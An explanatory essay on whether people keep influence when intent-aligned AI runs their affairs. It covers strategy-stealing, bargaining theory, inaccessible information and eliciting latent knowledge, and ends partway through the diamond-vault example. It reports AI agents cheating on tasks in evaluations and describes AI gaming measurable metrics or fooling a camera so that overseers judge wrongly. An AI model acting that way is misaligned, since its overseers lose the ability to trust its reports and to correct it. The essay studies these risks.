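# Whether people must understand their world to keep influence when AI is aligned to serve them

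## The question and the terms it turns on

An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what the person it works for wants it to do. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that are not intent-aligned. But even intent-aligned systems could run companies, markets and governments in ways their users cannot follow, and people disagree about whether those users would keep their influence over what happens. Some think they would, because each person's AI would compete and negotiate on that person's behalf. Others think that people who cannot tell how they are doing will lose their influence, or will keep it but be unable to use it.

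An invented example illustrates the disagreement. Alice owns a firm that makes pumps, and an AI runs it. The AI sets prices, hires contractors, decides what to build next and negotiates with suppliers, most of which also use AIs to negotiate. It tries to do as Alice asks. A few years ago she read its reports and questioned some of their claims. Now the firm has several thousand contracts that refer to one another, it trades in goods she has never heard of, and its plans change many times a day. She gets a monthly summary. The news is nearly always good, but she can't check it independently.

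On paper, Alice still has plenty of influence because she owns all the shares, can spend the profits, and can dismiss the AI and install another. But she could lose that influence even if her AI remains aligned with her. Rivals with better AI could win her customers or outnegotiate her. A change in company law could leave her shares worth little, and she might miss it among everything else that is changing. She could ask for the wrong thing and get it. She might also be unable to use her right to dismiss the AI because no other person or machine could take over the business.

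In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a similar figure: a person with a great deal of money on paper who gives instructions to subordinates, finds that nothing ever comes of them, and cannot work out whom to hold accountable. He was describing a world in which alignment has failed. It is harder to say whether Alice could end up in the same position with an AI that is on her side.

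### Alignment, requests and delegation

The definition of intent alignment above is Christiano's. It covers only what the AI is trying to do, not whether it succeeds. If Alice's AI goes into shipping because it wrongly believes she wants to, it is mistaken but still intent-aligned. "Trying" doesn't have to imply an inner life. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) treats a system's preferences as a summary of what it reliably does, and that reading is enough for Alice's purposes.

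A request is what a person actually asks for, not what they would ask for with more knowledge or thought. Alice asks for higher profits, but she would have asked for something else if she had known that the quickest way to get them was to close the plant in her home town. What she wants the AI to do is also narrower than what she wants in general. The forum question *What term do people use for the definition of alignment* gives the example of an employer who cares a lot about their ageing parents but does not intend an employee to look after them. An intent-aligned AI could likewise do everything Alice wants it to do without helping with much of what she cares about.

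Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal, and whoever carries it out, human or AI, the agent. Here Alice is the principal and her AI is the agent. According to the literature review in *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), delegation saves the principal's attention but becomes risky when the two sides' objectives diverge and the agent's behaviour is hard to monitor. Intent alignment deals with the divergence but doesn't make monitoring easier, and may make it harder, since an owner will hand more work to an AI that serves her well. The lack of monitoring might not matter, though. The same review cites the economist Wouter Dessein for the result that delegation is efficient only if the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's, and an aligned AI would seem to meet that condition. Much of the dispute about Alice is over whether having similar aims is enough when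 she no longer monitors her AI at all.

The question about Alice assumes that AI is aligned, but current systems are aligned only in part. An agent that cheats on a task is a fair example of one that isn't trying to do what its user wants. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one startup's safety tests, gives the share of runs in which AI agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026 the figure was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 8.0% and 18.6% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest rate, 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, appears in a Ukrainian news report on the tests, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every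 one of its capability evaluations. Even the lowest of these rates matters for someone in Alice's position. If it carried over to a firm that gives its agents a thousand tasks a day, which nobody has shown, they would cheat about eight times a day.

### Influence and bargaining power

Alice has influence to the extent that what she wants affects what happens. Her influence comes from money, property and legal rights, and from the people and machines that act on her instructions. Flexible influence is the part she can decide how to use later, such as cash in the bank but not a half-built factory. The phrase comes from *The strategy-stealing assumption*, a 2019 forum post by Christiano (under the username paulfchristiano). The post uses it in stating the assumption that any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence has a counterpart that a similarly sized group of humans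 could use.

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. A person can keep the first after losing the second. In their theory, real authority depends on who has what information, and an agent with more real authority shows more initiative while the principal loses control. Alice has formal authority over everything her firm does. Yet if the AI draws up the options and describes the trade-offs between them, a good part of the real authority has passed to the AI, even if she signs every decision herself. *Behavioural feasible set* makes this argument about managers who use AI for decision support, and it applies more strongly to an owner who has stopped reading the details.

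What Alice's resources are worth also depends on the deals she can strike. Bargaining power is the ability to get good terms from others. It depends partly on the disagreement point, which is what each party ends up with if bargaining fails. In the standard account, which John Nash published in 1950, two parties settle on the agreement that makes the product of their gains over their disagreement points as large as possible. Suppose that Alice's firm and a supplier can earn 10 million dollars a year between them if they work together, and that both care only about the money. If Alice gets *a* and the supplier gets *s*, with disagreement points *d*ₐ and *d*ₛ, they choose the split of the 10 million that maximises

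(*a* − *d*ₐ) × (*s* − *d*ₛ).

The solution gives each side its disagreement point plus half of what cooperation adds. If each could earn 2 million without the other, cooperation adds 6 million and each ends up with 5 million. If Alice loses her alternative and her disagreement point falls to zero, cooperation adds 8 million, and she ends up with 4 million and the supplier with 6 million, even though her pumps are as good as before.

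Later versions of the theory add a weight for advantages that the disagreement points leave out, such as patience, speed and the ability to commit. Mohseni reserves the term "bargaining power" for this weight. In the wider sense, the term covers both the weight and the alternatives, and Alice has reason to care about both. If the weight gives the supplier three quarters of the 8 million, she is left with 2 million.

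She may well have been better off before the supplier came along. Suppose she used to earn 3 million a year alone, but the supplier can now outbid her for steel, so without a deal she earns nothing. She will accept the 2 million, and she is right to, given that alternative. Mohseni's paper depends on the gap between what a party had before the other one came along and its disagreement point now. Bargaining guarantees a party only the disagreement point, and the theory doesn't tie that point to what the party had before. So both sides can sign willingly, with no waste and no threats of war, and the weaker one can still be worse off than if they had never met.

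Mohseni mostly considers bargains between humanity and AI that has its own goals. He notes that if AI remains a tool, the other party is whoever controls it. Alice's case is mainly of the second kind, because she deals with other people whose AI works for them as hers works for her, though there may also be some AI that works for nobody.

### Understanding a plan and evaluating it

A person understands a plan when they themselves grasp why it works. They evaluate a plan when they follow a procedure, perhaps with AI help, to judge whether it is good, and they can do this without understanding it.

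Suppose Alice's AI proposes moving her company's warehouse because the lease ends in March, the landlord wants twice the rent, and a building near the port is cheaper and closer to customers. Alice understands this plan, since she can follow each step and could explain it to someone else. The AI then proposes renegotiating 3,000 supply contracts in a particular order, based on a forecast of how several hundred other firms' AI systems will respond. This plan is too complex for anyone to follow in full. Alice has AI systems from two other developers look for flaws and challenge each other's findings, and a third system scores the plan on the findings that survive. It scores 94 out of 100, and she approves it. She has evaluated the plan but doesn't understand it, because she couldn't explain why the contracts must be renegotiated in that order.

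Issa Rice and Wei Dai drew this distinction in the discussion under paulfchristiano's post, while trying to work out what sort of AI he had in mind. He replied that he did not use the words that way. Whether an AI helped does not determine which side of the distinction a case falls on. If a tutoring system lectured Alice for a month and she then saw why the contracts had to go in that order, she would understand the plan. Dai acknowledged that the distinction blurs when other people take part in the procedure, as they do on any company board.

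The distinction matters because each standard has a drawback. Dai pointed out that an AI which takes only actions its user can understand cannot match a strategy that is beyond human understanding. If Alice insists on understanding everything, she has to give up the 3,000 contracts, while a competitor who settles for evaluation does not. If she too settles for evaluation, she depends on the procedure. A score of 94 is only as reliable as the systems that produced it, and they may miss inaccessible information, meaning facts that her AI knows but that she can neither check nor get at through training on what she can check.

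People can have influence without complete understanding. Voters do not understand the power grid, but they can still vote out a government that lets it fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines meaningful human agency as people's practical ability, working through suitable institutions, to shape the objectives that matter, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. The definition explicitly does not require people to supervise every action or understand every component. The paper puts agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but only as shorthand, since no one has a calibrated way to measure it. A decline in agency is not enough for permanent disempowerment, which requires that people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Formal authority could persist after effective influence has gone, and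 people might still be numerous and prosperous.

Alice is a doubtful case under this definition. She can certainly state objectives. She can object to a decision, but she would have to rely on other AI systems to tell her whether her objection made sense. She can revise the arrangement only if a replacement for her AI exists and she sees a reason to look for one.

### Keeping influence, using it and noticing its loss

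"Does Alice still have influence?" is really three questions, and an answer to one of them can easily pass for an answer to another.

One question is whether she keeps her resources and control. This depends on her shares, bank balances, enforceable rights and working passwords, and a sufficiently capable auditor could settle it without speaking to her.

Another question is whether she can use what she has for the things she cares about. Suppose the firm has made Alice one of the richest people in her country, and she wants her home town to be a good place to grow up in. She no longer knows what work the children there will do, what her money could change, or whether the "school" her AI proposes to build is what she would call a school. So she doesn't know how to help the town, even though the auditor's report is excellent.

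We can also ask whether she could tell if she had lost her resources or her control. A competitor could have acquired everything valuable in the firm two years ago, through a long series of lawful contracts, while the monthly summary still reads as if this had never happened. An aligned AI that knew of the loss would ordinarily try to tell her. So the case requires that the AI was itself outwitted, that it can't explain the loss in terms she can act on, or perhaps just that she asked long ago for very short summaries.

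The answers can differ. Alice could lose everything and know exactly how much she had lost, or keep everything and have her AI spend it just as she would wish, without ever being able to confirm this. Over time, though, the questions affect one another, because an owner who cannot see that something is wrong has no reason to correct it. Christiano gave Filan two reasons why people would find it hard to take work back from AI. There may be no comparably efficient alternative, and people may be unsure whether things are going well until the systems already control the means of replacing them. He was speaking of AI that does not do what people want. If Alice's AI did what she wanted, she would be just as dependent on it for lack of an alternative, and no less uncertain, but her own AI would have no motive to exploit that uncertainty.

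Option value is the value of keeping choices open until a person knows better which to choose. An AI guided by option value would first put Alice in a strong position and then, in paulfchristiano's words, "ask the user later".

Preferences on reflection are what a person would want after suitable thought and learning, rather than what they say they want now. In *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), an AI that serves such preferences is like a trustee, who may go against a person's short-term wishes for that person's own good, while an AI that sticks to requests is like a delegate, who does as told.

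## The case that aligned AI can hold influence for people who do not understand

The main argument that people could keep their influence without following events starts with people competing against AI that does not serve them. Suppose this unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. paulfchristiano gives reasons to hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources would eventually go to things humans like. People would need their own AI that is as good at gaining influence as the unaligned AI and gains it for them, but they would not have to outthink the unaligned AI themselves.

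### Ninety-nine groups and one AI

The argument goes back to a theorem Jessica Taylor proved in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. She considers games in which players divide a fixed prize. Each player picks an action, and player *i* receives a share *s*ᵢ that depends on everyone's actions and on an unknown fact about the world, *x*. No share is negative and the shares always add up to 1, which makes the game unit-sum. The game is also symmetric, meaning that if two players swapped actions, they would swap shares.

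Suppose there are 100 players, one AI and 99 groups of humans, each with 1% of the resources. The AI draws its action at random from some policy π, and each human group independently draws its own action from π as well. All 100 players then follow the same policy in a game that treats them alike, so they all have the same expected share. Since the shares add up to 1, each player's expected share is 1/100, and the humans together expect 99/100. This is true whatever *x* is, so the humans can be entirely ignorant of *x*, the fact that determines which actions succeed.

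In general, Taylor shows that a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, for any whole number *k* above 1, can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize in expectation. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that no better guarantee is possible. Suppose five players each pick red or blue, and whoever picked the less popular colour splits the prize. Two of them team up and always pick one of each. If the other three split two and one, the winning colour has one player from each team, so each team gets half. If the three all pick the same colour, they get nothing. So a team with 60% of the players can't get more than 50% of the prize. Two of its members can copy the opposing pair, but the third is left over. Ninety-nine groups facing a single AI don't have this problem.

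Minorities get no such guarantee. Suppose 100 players each name a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who name the most popular number split the prize. If 51 of them secretly agree on a number chosen at random, anyone outside the group has one chance in a thousand of naming it and sharing the prize. Taylor's theorem is about what humanity as a whole can keep when it starts with nearly everything, so it doesn't protect Alice, the owner of the pump firm, from other people whose AI serves them.

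Humans also have to know the AI's policy before they can copy it, and the policy has to make sense for them. Both conditions are hard to meet outside a game. A firm that owns a harbour can't make money by doing what a firm that owns a forest does. Taylor suggests treating an action as a way of turning one's circumstances into resources, but says it isn't obvious how to work out that way from another agent's behaviour. A small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, but this matters less here because the 99 groups act independently and don't need shared secrets.

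### Why the influence has to be flexible

Christiano thinks this argument carries over to the real world only if the strategy-stealing assumption holds. The assumption is that a similarly sized group of humans could match any strategy an unaligned AI could use, and gain about as much flexible influence from it. The name comes from game theory, where one can sometimes prove that the second player has no sure way to win, because the first player could use the same strategy. That proof doesn't support the assumption, because it covers two players who take turns, while the contest over the future has many players acting at once.

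The word "flexible" is there because people don't yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI that wants paperclips knows from the start what its resources are for. If the only route to power were to build paperclip factories, people could match the AI step for step but would end up with factories of little use to them. Money, land, energy and computing power, by contrast, are useful for almost any goal. The assumption therefore requires that the best ways of gaining influence involve acquiring resources of this general kind. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an undated essay, adds that people need not worry much about strategies that don't. If an AI with 10% of the world's power uses it all to make paperclips, people have lost that 10%, but the AI has gained no means of taking the rest.

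Christiano admits that he has no clean argument for the assumption. He expects agents with different preferences to eventually reach efficient outcomes, meaning ones they could not all agree to change, though bargaining failures could prevent this. He also thinks that people today can do little about what is physically possible in the long run, because that depends mostly on distant stars. Their decisions might speed up or delay space settlement by decades, but astronomical events take billions of years. He concludes that, apart from causing extinction, people mainly affect the long run by changing how much weight different preferences carry. Much of that weight comes from resources, and an aligned AI can gather resources exactly as an unaligned one would, but for the people it serves.

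He gives examples that fit less well. A group can gain influence by working with people who share its values. A majority can copy this from a minority but not the reverse, because a minority has fewer people to work with. A parliament with obscure rules might also allow a manoeuvre that helps only one set of values. People with other values would then need the option of setting up a different parliament, and he is unsure that even this would be enough.

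### What the owner has to know

Suppose one of Alice's rivals has an AI that discovers a profitable order in which to renegotiate thousands of contracts. If Alice's AI is equally capable, it can find something similar for her firm, and the profits go to her. She doesn't have to know what either AI did.

The user does have to make the right request. In the discussion under Paul Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected that an AI which defers to its user will also defer to her mistakes. Christiano answered that he didn't have in mind instructions like "start a car company". It would be better, he said, to ask the AI to make her money and keep her in control of the company and its profits, and better still to ask it to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". Dai replied that Christiano's earlier writings had described much narrower preferences than that. In Christiano's answer,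 the AI would judge which resources are worth having, and its judgement would reflect everything that unaligned AIs know about the matter. The user might therefore want the AI to acquire helpful resources even if she couldn't tell which ones they were.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives human understanding a larger role. Its main concern is that people can't conceive of the strategies that AI systems use, and so can't copy them. It gives the example of a hedge fund that has a million dollars and accidentally gives $100,000 of it to a competitor. The fund splits the rest into nine smaller funds and has each of them copy the competitor. This could fail because the competitor hides its methods, or because the nine funds lack the engineers to carry them out. But the essay also says that skill and information can partly replace each other. A fund that had the competitor's code and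 data could manage without good engineers, and a fund with good enough engineers might need no more guidance than "do the best thing to make money".

That last observation favours Christiano. With an aligned AI as capable as the competition, Alice is like a fund with excellent engineers. Neither she nor her AI needs to learn the rival's strategy, because her AI can work out one that is just as good. Taylor's condition that the majority must know the minority's policy therefore matters much less. But Alice does need AI of equal ability. The same essay imagines two firms that start with $50 each. One triples its money every year and the other doubles it, so after five years the faster firm has 88% of the total.

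Alice can also use her AI as an adviser. If parliament is considering a change to company law that would make her shares worth little, she doesn't have to read the bill. She can give her AI a standing request to warn her about anything that would reduce her control, and to vote and lobby accordingly. People would want this out of ordinary self-interest alone. But it only works if the AI notices the threat in time and Alice or her AI can do something about it.

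### Eleven ways the assumption can fail

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could be false. The last column of this table addresses whether people would be safer if they understood the world better, a question his post does not discuss item by item.

| Way it can fail | What goes wrong | Christiano's view | Would understanding help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | People can build powerful AI but can't make it serve them | The most important failure | Yes, by exposing bad AI |
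| Value drift over generations | Later generations want different things | A low priority | Partly |
| Other alignment problems | Institutions pursue aims of their own | Real, but less serious than AI alignment | Yes |
| Human fragility | People need protection that machines don't | An extreme remedy would work | No |
| Persuasion as fragility | Someone changes what the owner wants, and her AI follows | Possibly worse than physical fragility | Partly |
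| Asymmetric persuasion | Some values are easier to talk people into | More important than fragility | Partly |
| Value-sensitive bargaining | A minority makes threats that the majority can't copy | No strong view, but could be a big deal | No |
| Recklessness | Some agents take risks that others won't | Not a big deal | No |
| Short-term unity and coordination | Agents with simple goals join forces more easily | Probably not a big problem | Not much |
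| Simulations | Some of humanity's influence may run through simulated civilisations | No obvious effect | Unclear |
| Other preferences | People spend resources on things besides the long run | Mostly minor, though he isn't confident | Not much |

Understanding helps most when people might otherwise trust the wrong thing, such as an institution. Christiano fears that society could end up optimising for some generalisation of short-term metrics, if large groups of people are much more effective when they do so. People who could see that a hospital's targets no longer had anything to do with patients would at least know what to change. Christiano thinks institutions are weak for now, because a company gets most of its strength from employees and shareholders who want wages and dividends, and a bureaucracy is poor at defending itself.

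In the discussion under the post, he added another failure that particularly worries him. People may give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. This is an ordinary mistake that someone who understood the AI wouldn't make. Someone who only evaluated the AI, by having several trustworthy systems examine it first, might avoid the mistake too.

The generational case is harder to classify. A 16th-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had no good way to act on them, and more insight would not have helped. Christiano isn't much troubled by this, partly because today's values are the product of many handovers from one generation to the next. He worries more about changes unlike those of the past, such as genetic engineering that alters what people want. Understanding the effects of such changes in advance would help people decide whether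 to make them.

#### Human fragility

An AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people live on. An AI aligned with people gains nothing by making the same threats, because those attacks wouldn't harm paperclips. Machines, however, rely on complicated infrastructure, and Christiano allows that this could be the greater weakness.

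Part of the problem is that Alice's AI doesn't hold a finished list of her wishes, but plans to ask her later. This lets her delegate without understanding, but it also means the AI needs her to be alive and able to answer. If she dies, it may have a fortune and nobody to tell it what the fortune is for. An AI with a fixed goal doesn't depend on anyone in this way. Christiano's extreme remedy is to put some people in cold storage and revive them when it is safe. He believes this would work and almost certainly won't be necessary, and that most people would hate a world in which it was.

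*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* suggests copying how an AI thinks instead of what it does. Thinking that would find a clever way to kill everyone might also be useful to the people it threatens. It would certainly help them anticipate an attack, but it wouldn't let them defend themselves with as few resources as the attack takes. Taylor's argument depends on both sides getting the same return from the same resources, and here they might not.

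#### Value-sensitive bargaining

In Christiano's example, 99% of agents hold one set of values, X, and 1% hold another, Y. The Y-agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get an even split, and the X-agents cannot copy this threat.

Under Nash's bargaining solution, a threat to destroy everything could produce an even split. Suppose control of the whole world is worth 100 and each side cares only about its own share. Without threats, the disagreement points (what each side gets if bargaining fails) are 99 for the X-agents and 1 for the Y-agents. These already add up to 100, so there is nothing to bargain over. If the Y-agents can commit to destroying everything unless there is a deal, both disagreement points fall to zero. The X-agents' share *x* is then the value that maximises *x* × (100 − *x*), which is 50. The X-agents gain nothing by making the same threat back, because the disagreement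 points are already zero. The Y-agents risk 1 to gain 49, whereas the X-agents would have to risk 99 to gain only 1.

The example breaks Taylor's unit-sum condition, since the shares of a destroyed world add up to zero. Understanding also would not help the X-agents, who could follow every step of the reasoning and still have to choose between giving way and risking the world's destruction. They would do better with a way to stop the Y-agents from carrying out the threat, or a reputation for never giving in to threats. Christiano notes that bargaining could matter in milder ways too, because groups will want to trade and may care about what others do with their own share.

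#### Recklessness and coordination

Recklessness works in a similar way, even between equals. Imagine that two groups will each get 50 if they both develop some technology carefully. Either could take a shortcut that has a 20% chance of destroying everything and otherwise gives it 70 and the other group 30. The reckless group counts destruction as zero, so the shortcut is worth 0.8 × 70 = 56 to it, and it is willing to take it. The cautious group counts destruction as −100, so the shortcut is worth only 36 to it and it can't credibly threaten to take it. If the reckless group takes the shortcut, the cautious group's expected outcome is worth 4, so the cautious group would rather give the reckless group 56 and keep 44. The reckless group then gains without anyone taking the risk. This could happen even if both groups had perfectly aligned AI and understood the situation completely.

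Christiano thinks people who try to kill everyone pose a greater extinction risk than people who are reckless. Fewer people are trying, but he thinks it is much easier to cause extinction deliberately than by accident. He calls this a contingent fact about technology and says he could easily be wrong.

Coordination is another obstacle. AI systems with long-term goals that are easy to write down could agree on an explicit compromise and then act together. People who only want flexible resources can't do this as easily, because they don't yet know what they would be compromising between. One of Christiano's solutions is a lottery in which a hundred people pool their resources and one of them wins control of everything, perhaps after some years in which they grow wiser and bargain over what the winner may do. People could also divide what they produce together and vote on how to use it. These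 schemes work best among people who trust each other or want similar things, and he thinks they are good enough to prevent a serious problem.

#### Other preferences

People care about many things besides their influence over the distant future. Christiano considers an unaligned AI that has 1% of the world's resources and spends all of it on long-run influence, while humans have 99% and spend a tenth of that. If influence is proportional to spending, the AI's share is

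0.01 / (0.01 + 0.099) ≈ 0.092,

or about 9%, which he rounds to 10%. The humans keep about 91%. The result depends heavily on how much they set aside. If they spent half their resources on the long run, the AI would end up with about 2%. If they spent a hundredth, it would end up with just over half.

Christiano treats this as a one-time advantage. He suggests counting only people's preferences about the long term. Counted this way, the AI starts with 9% of the weight and strategy-stealing lets it keep that share, though a majority could recover some of it by taxing savers. If the difference in spending recurred every year and the AI reinvested its gains, the gap would keep growing.

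The humans in this example may not have lost anything they should regret, since they spent nine tenths of their resources on things they wanted. If Alice spends her profits on her home town this year, she has less influence over the year 3000, but she may be content with that. Wei Dai objected in the discussion that people might, on reflection, wish they had given the long run more weight. In that case, even a one-time loss could deprive them of much of what the universe could have offered.

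An agent without scruples could also pull ahead of people who won't lie or ruin others to gain resources. Christiano says that if people's scruples are strong, the assumption probably fails unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. He mostly expects people's short-term wants to be compatible with defending themselves and acquiring resources, but he isn't confident of it.

### An AI that is better at some goals than others

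A single person's goals can compete with each other, much like the different agents discussed so far. Evan Hubinger (2020), in *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy-stealing*, asks whether a method of building AI is equally good at producing systems for every goal its users might have.

To compare goals, Hubinger needs a measure of how well a system pursues each one. He ranks all possible actions by how well they serve a goal *U* and uses a quantilizer, a crude system that picks at random from the top fraction *q* of them. The optimisation power of a real system *M* for that goal is −log₂ *q*, where *q* is the smallest fraction at which the quantilizer does at least as well as *M*. A system that does as well as a random pick from the best 1/32 of actions has 5 bits, and one that matches a random pick from roughly the best millionth has 20. Each extra bit halves the set of actions.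 Because the measure is based on rank, it can compare goals that are easy to satisfy with goals that are hard.

A training method is compatible with strategy-stealing, in Hubinger's sense, if the AI's optimisation power has a small standard deviation across the goals that people might want it to pursue. Suppose Alice's AI has 20 bits of optimisation power for raising profits and 5 bits for making her town a good place to grow up in. Its training method fails the test badly, although the AI sincerely tries to do both.

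Hubinger gives the example of Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, who wants Google to make money and presumably also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in good shape. If his AI is much better at making money than at serving his other values, he might give it a great deal of power to do so without realising that those values will lose out in the long run. Or he might realise this but have to do it anyway, because other companies are using similar systems. Better understanding would prevent the first outcome but not the second. Hubinger says that current training methods favour goals that are easy to measure, so this failure could affect people whose AI is intent-aligned.

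The definition is technically difficult because identifying the top fraction of actions requires a starting distribution over them. Hubinger proposes one that gives simple policies more weight. A commenter pointed out that a goal that takes longer to describe will then seem to demand more optimisation power, even from a method that serves all goals equally well. Hubinger agreed that the measure should correct for description length. Nobody has a practical way to compute these numbers for a large AI system, so for now the definition is more useful for stating the problem than for testing anything.

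### How far the assumption holds

Christiano thinks the strategy-stealing assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation that people can act as if it were, and then study how it fails. He values it partly because it makes alignment research easier. Researchers would only have to build an AI that lets people keep up with unaligned AI, not one that knows what a good future looks like, and could leave the rest for later. He also thinks the assumption understates what a large majority can do, because the majority can stop a minority from doing something bad instead of copying it.

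Other alignment researchers have concluded from the same list of failures that the assumption is false and not worth much attention. That seems too strong for people whose AI is aligned. Alignment rules out Christiano's most important failure by definition, and he can plausibly call several of the others small. But solving alignment doesn't remove the remaining problems with threats and fragility, and he doesn't estimate how large they are.

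In 2025 and 2026 much of the dispute was about whether the contest for long-run resources would be close to unit-sum once AI was aligned. Supporters of this view argue that people who care about the distant future mostly want resources, and that when one group gets a galaxy, the others can't have it. Sceptics point to wars that could destroy what both sides want, and to races in which each side burns resources to reach new territory first. Waste alone doesn't make the assumption false, because if both sides burn half of what they have, their shares stay the same, and both have a reason to agree to stop. The shares shift when one side minds the waste less. An agent that values expansion for its own sake has no reason to agree to stop, and people who want to use a galaxy can't copy its willingness to burn it.

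Even if the assumption is true, people might not get what they want. In the discussion under the post, Wei Dai noticed that he and Christiano had both been using the term in two ways. Sometimes it meant only that people could capture their share of flexible influence, and sometimes it also meant that doing so would lead to an acceptable outcome. Taylor's symmetry argument bears only on the narrower claim. It gives a reason to think that Alice and everyone else could end up owning 99% of the future, but it doesn't address whether they would know what to do with it.

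## The case that people lose influence when they cannot check how they are doing

Christiano himself raised one of the main objections to the strategy-stealing argument. To keep up with unaligned AI, people need a good strategy to exist, and they, or an AI acting for them, must also recognise that it is good. In 2020 he argued that recognising it could be the hard part, because whether a strategy leaves people better off may depend on facts that AI systems know and people can't access.

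### What makes information inaccessible

Christiano's example is a model that predicts what a person will say next. Suppose Alice's AI learns to predict what a supplier's manager will say in negotiations. Alice can check the predictions by waiting for him to speak. To predict him well, the AI may have built up a detailed picture of his thoughts, including that he is bluffing about having another buyer. But the AI may still be unable to tell Alice about the bluff. Its training rewarded it for predicting his words, which gave it no reason to develop the extra machinery it would need to describe his thoughts in a way she could understand.

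Information is accessible, in Christiano's sense, if people can reach it by direct checking, by transfer, or by a combination of the two, and inaccessible otherwise. Direct checking means verifying a claim using other accessible information. Transfer happens when the simplest model that correctly answers the questions people can check also correctly answers some that they can't. For example, a model that predicts tomorrow by simulating physics might predict next year just as well, although nobody trained it to. Christiano finds transfer "kind of dicey" and doesn't know whether long-range predictions are accessible. In practice accessibility is a matter of degree, since some things can be checked but only with a lot of work.

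Alice can open her bank statement to check what it shows, but she cares about who really controls the account and what would happen if she tried to spend the money. Successfully making a $1,000 payment wouldn't show that she could withdraw $10 million against the wishes of someone who had quietly gained control of the bank's systems. Christiano gives many similar examples, including that people can see how senators vote but not the alliances behind the votes, and that they can tell whether an argument is convincing more easily than whether it is correct.

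### The company run on metrics

Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision by A/B testing, trying two versions of something and keeping whichever scores better on an easily checked measure. He expects the company to use up every resource it can't measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, it would lose its customers' goodwill, its research would stop, and regulators would eventually take action against it.

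Suppose Alice's firm tests a cheaper seal for its pumps. It sells 1,000 pumps with the old seal and 1,000 with the new one, and after 90 days customers have returned the same number of each. The new seal saves $4 a pump, so the firm adopts it. Three years later the new seals start to leak. One such mistake wouldn't ruin the firm, but the firm tests hundreds of changes a year. A change can pass the test because it is a real improvement or because it moves a cost somewhere the firm doesn't measure. Once the firm has made the easy improvements, more and more of the changes that pass will be the kind that moves costs. Competitors can make this worse by hiding the real costs of the deals they offer.

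No successful company works like this, because managers also use their judgement about things they can't measure. Alice's AI may have excellent judgement too, and may know that the seals will leak. But it is hard to get it to use that knowledge for her if she can only train it on results she can measure. Christiano fears that such facts will be critical to running businesses at a superhuman level, and that people who rely on what they can measure will lose to those who don't have to.

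### When this becomes dangerous

Inaccessible information is harmless in some circumstances. Christiano thinks it becomes a safety problem when three conditions hold:

1. People care about inaccessible facts, so they can't judge a plan by its accessible results alone.
2. Inaccessible facts give a competitive advantage to whoever can act on them.
3. Some AI systems can use such facts to gain influence, for instance because they pursue a long-term goal that is itself accessible.

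The first condition almost certainly holds. People want to be safe and happy, not to look that way on camera. Someone who cared only about how long they lived might escape the problem if an AI's predictions of their lifespan were accessible, since they could ask for the plan with the longest predicted lifespan. But Christiano is sceptical that any accessible quantity captures everything people care about.

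The third condition turns a missed opportunity into a danger. If no AI could plan with inaccessible facts, everyone would be equally limited. But suppose that developers train an AI to maximise its reward over the next 50 minutes, and that this generalises to maximising reward over the next 50 years. The AI then has a long-term goal and can use everything it knows to pursue it. Christiano points out that people need how well things are really going for them to be accessible if they are to flourish, whereas any long-term goal that benefits from influence is enough to make an AI dangerous. Developers who fail to make AI pursue people's flourishing may still accidentally make it pursue one of these other goals.

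If every AI is intent-aligned, the third condition fails in its original form, because no AI pursues a goal of its own. Something similar could still happen among people if training favours easily measured goals, as Hubinger says it does. Over time, owners who want only the largest possible account balance might gain at the expense of people like Alice, who wants her town to be a good place to grow up in.

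### Asking to be kept in control

Christiano suggests that Alice ask her AI to make her money and keep her in control, but here too she may not be able to check whether it has done so.

Her firm might sign 300 supply contracts over two years, each letting the supplier leave if the firm replaces its AI. A report that she is in full control would still be formally correct, but she could no longer dismiss the AI without ruining the firm. She wouldn't learn this from any one contract, because the firm could easily survive losing a single supplier.

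Wei Dai asked Christiano whether this undermined his earlier proposal, in which the AI would rely on what its user would want on reflection. Christiano agreed that it might, because even a person's considered short-term preferences depend on how good their situation actually is, which depends on which technologies are valuable, who is allied with whom, and whether anyone is manipulating them. He counts this as part of the alignment problem. If unaligned AI identifies a valuable resource, and aligned AI doesn't or can't connect that fact to what its users want, developers have failed to build aligned AI that can compete. He added that he had not become more pessimistic overall and was trying to identify the hardest cases.

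### Two reporters with the same score

An obvious solution is to train AI to report what it knows. The Alignment Research Center calls this problem eliciting latent knowledge. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain it with an AI that operates the machinery of a vault protecting a diamond. Part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show if the AI takes a proposed series of actions. People judge these videos, and the AI carries out actions whose predicted videos they like.

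Some actions might produce a good video by fooling the camera. Suppose a thief will take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. The people watching will see only a diamond, as the predictor correctly forecasts. It could hardly make that forecast without representing, in some sense, the picture that will be there.

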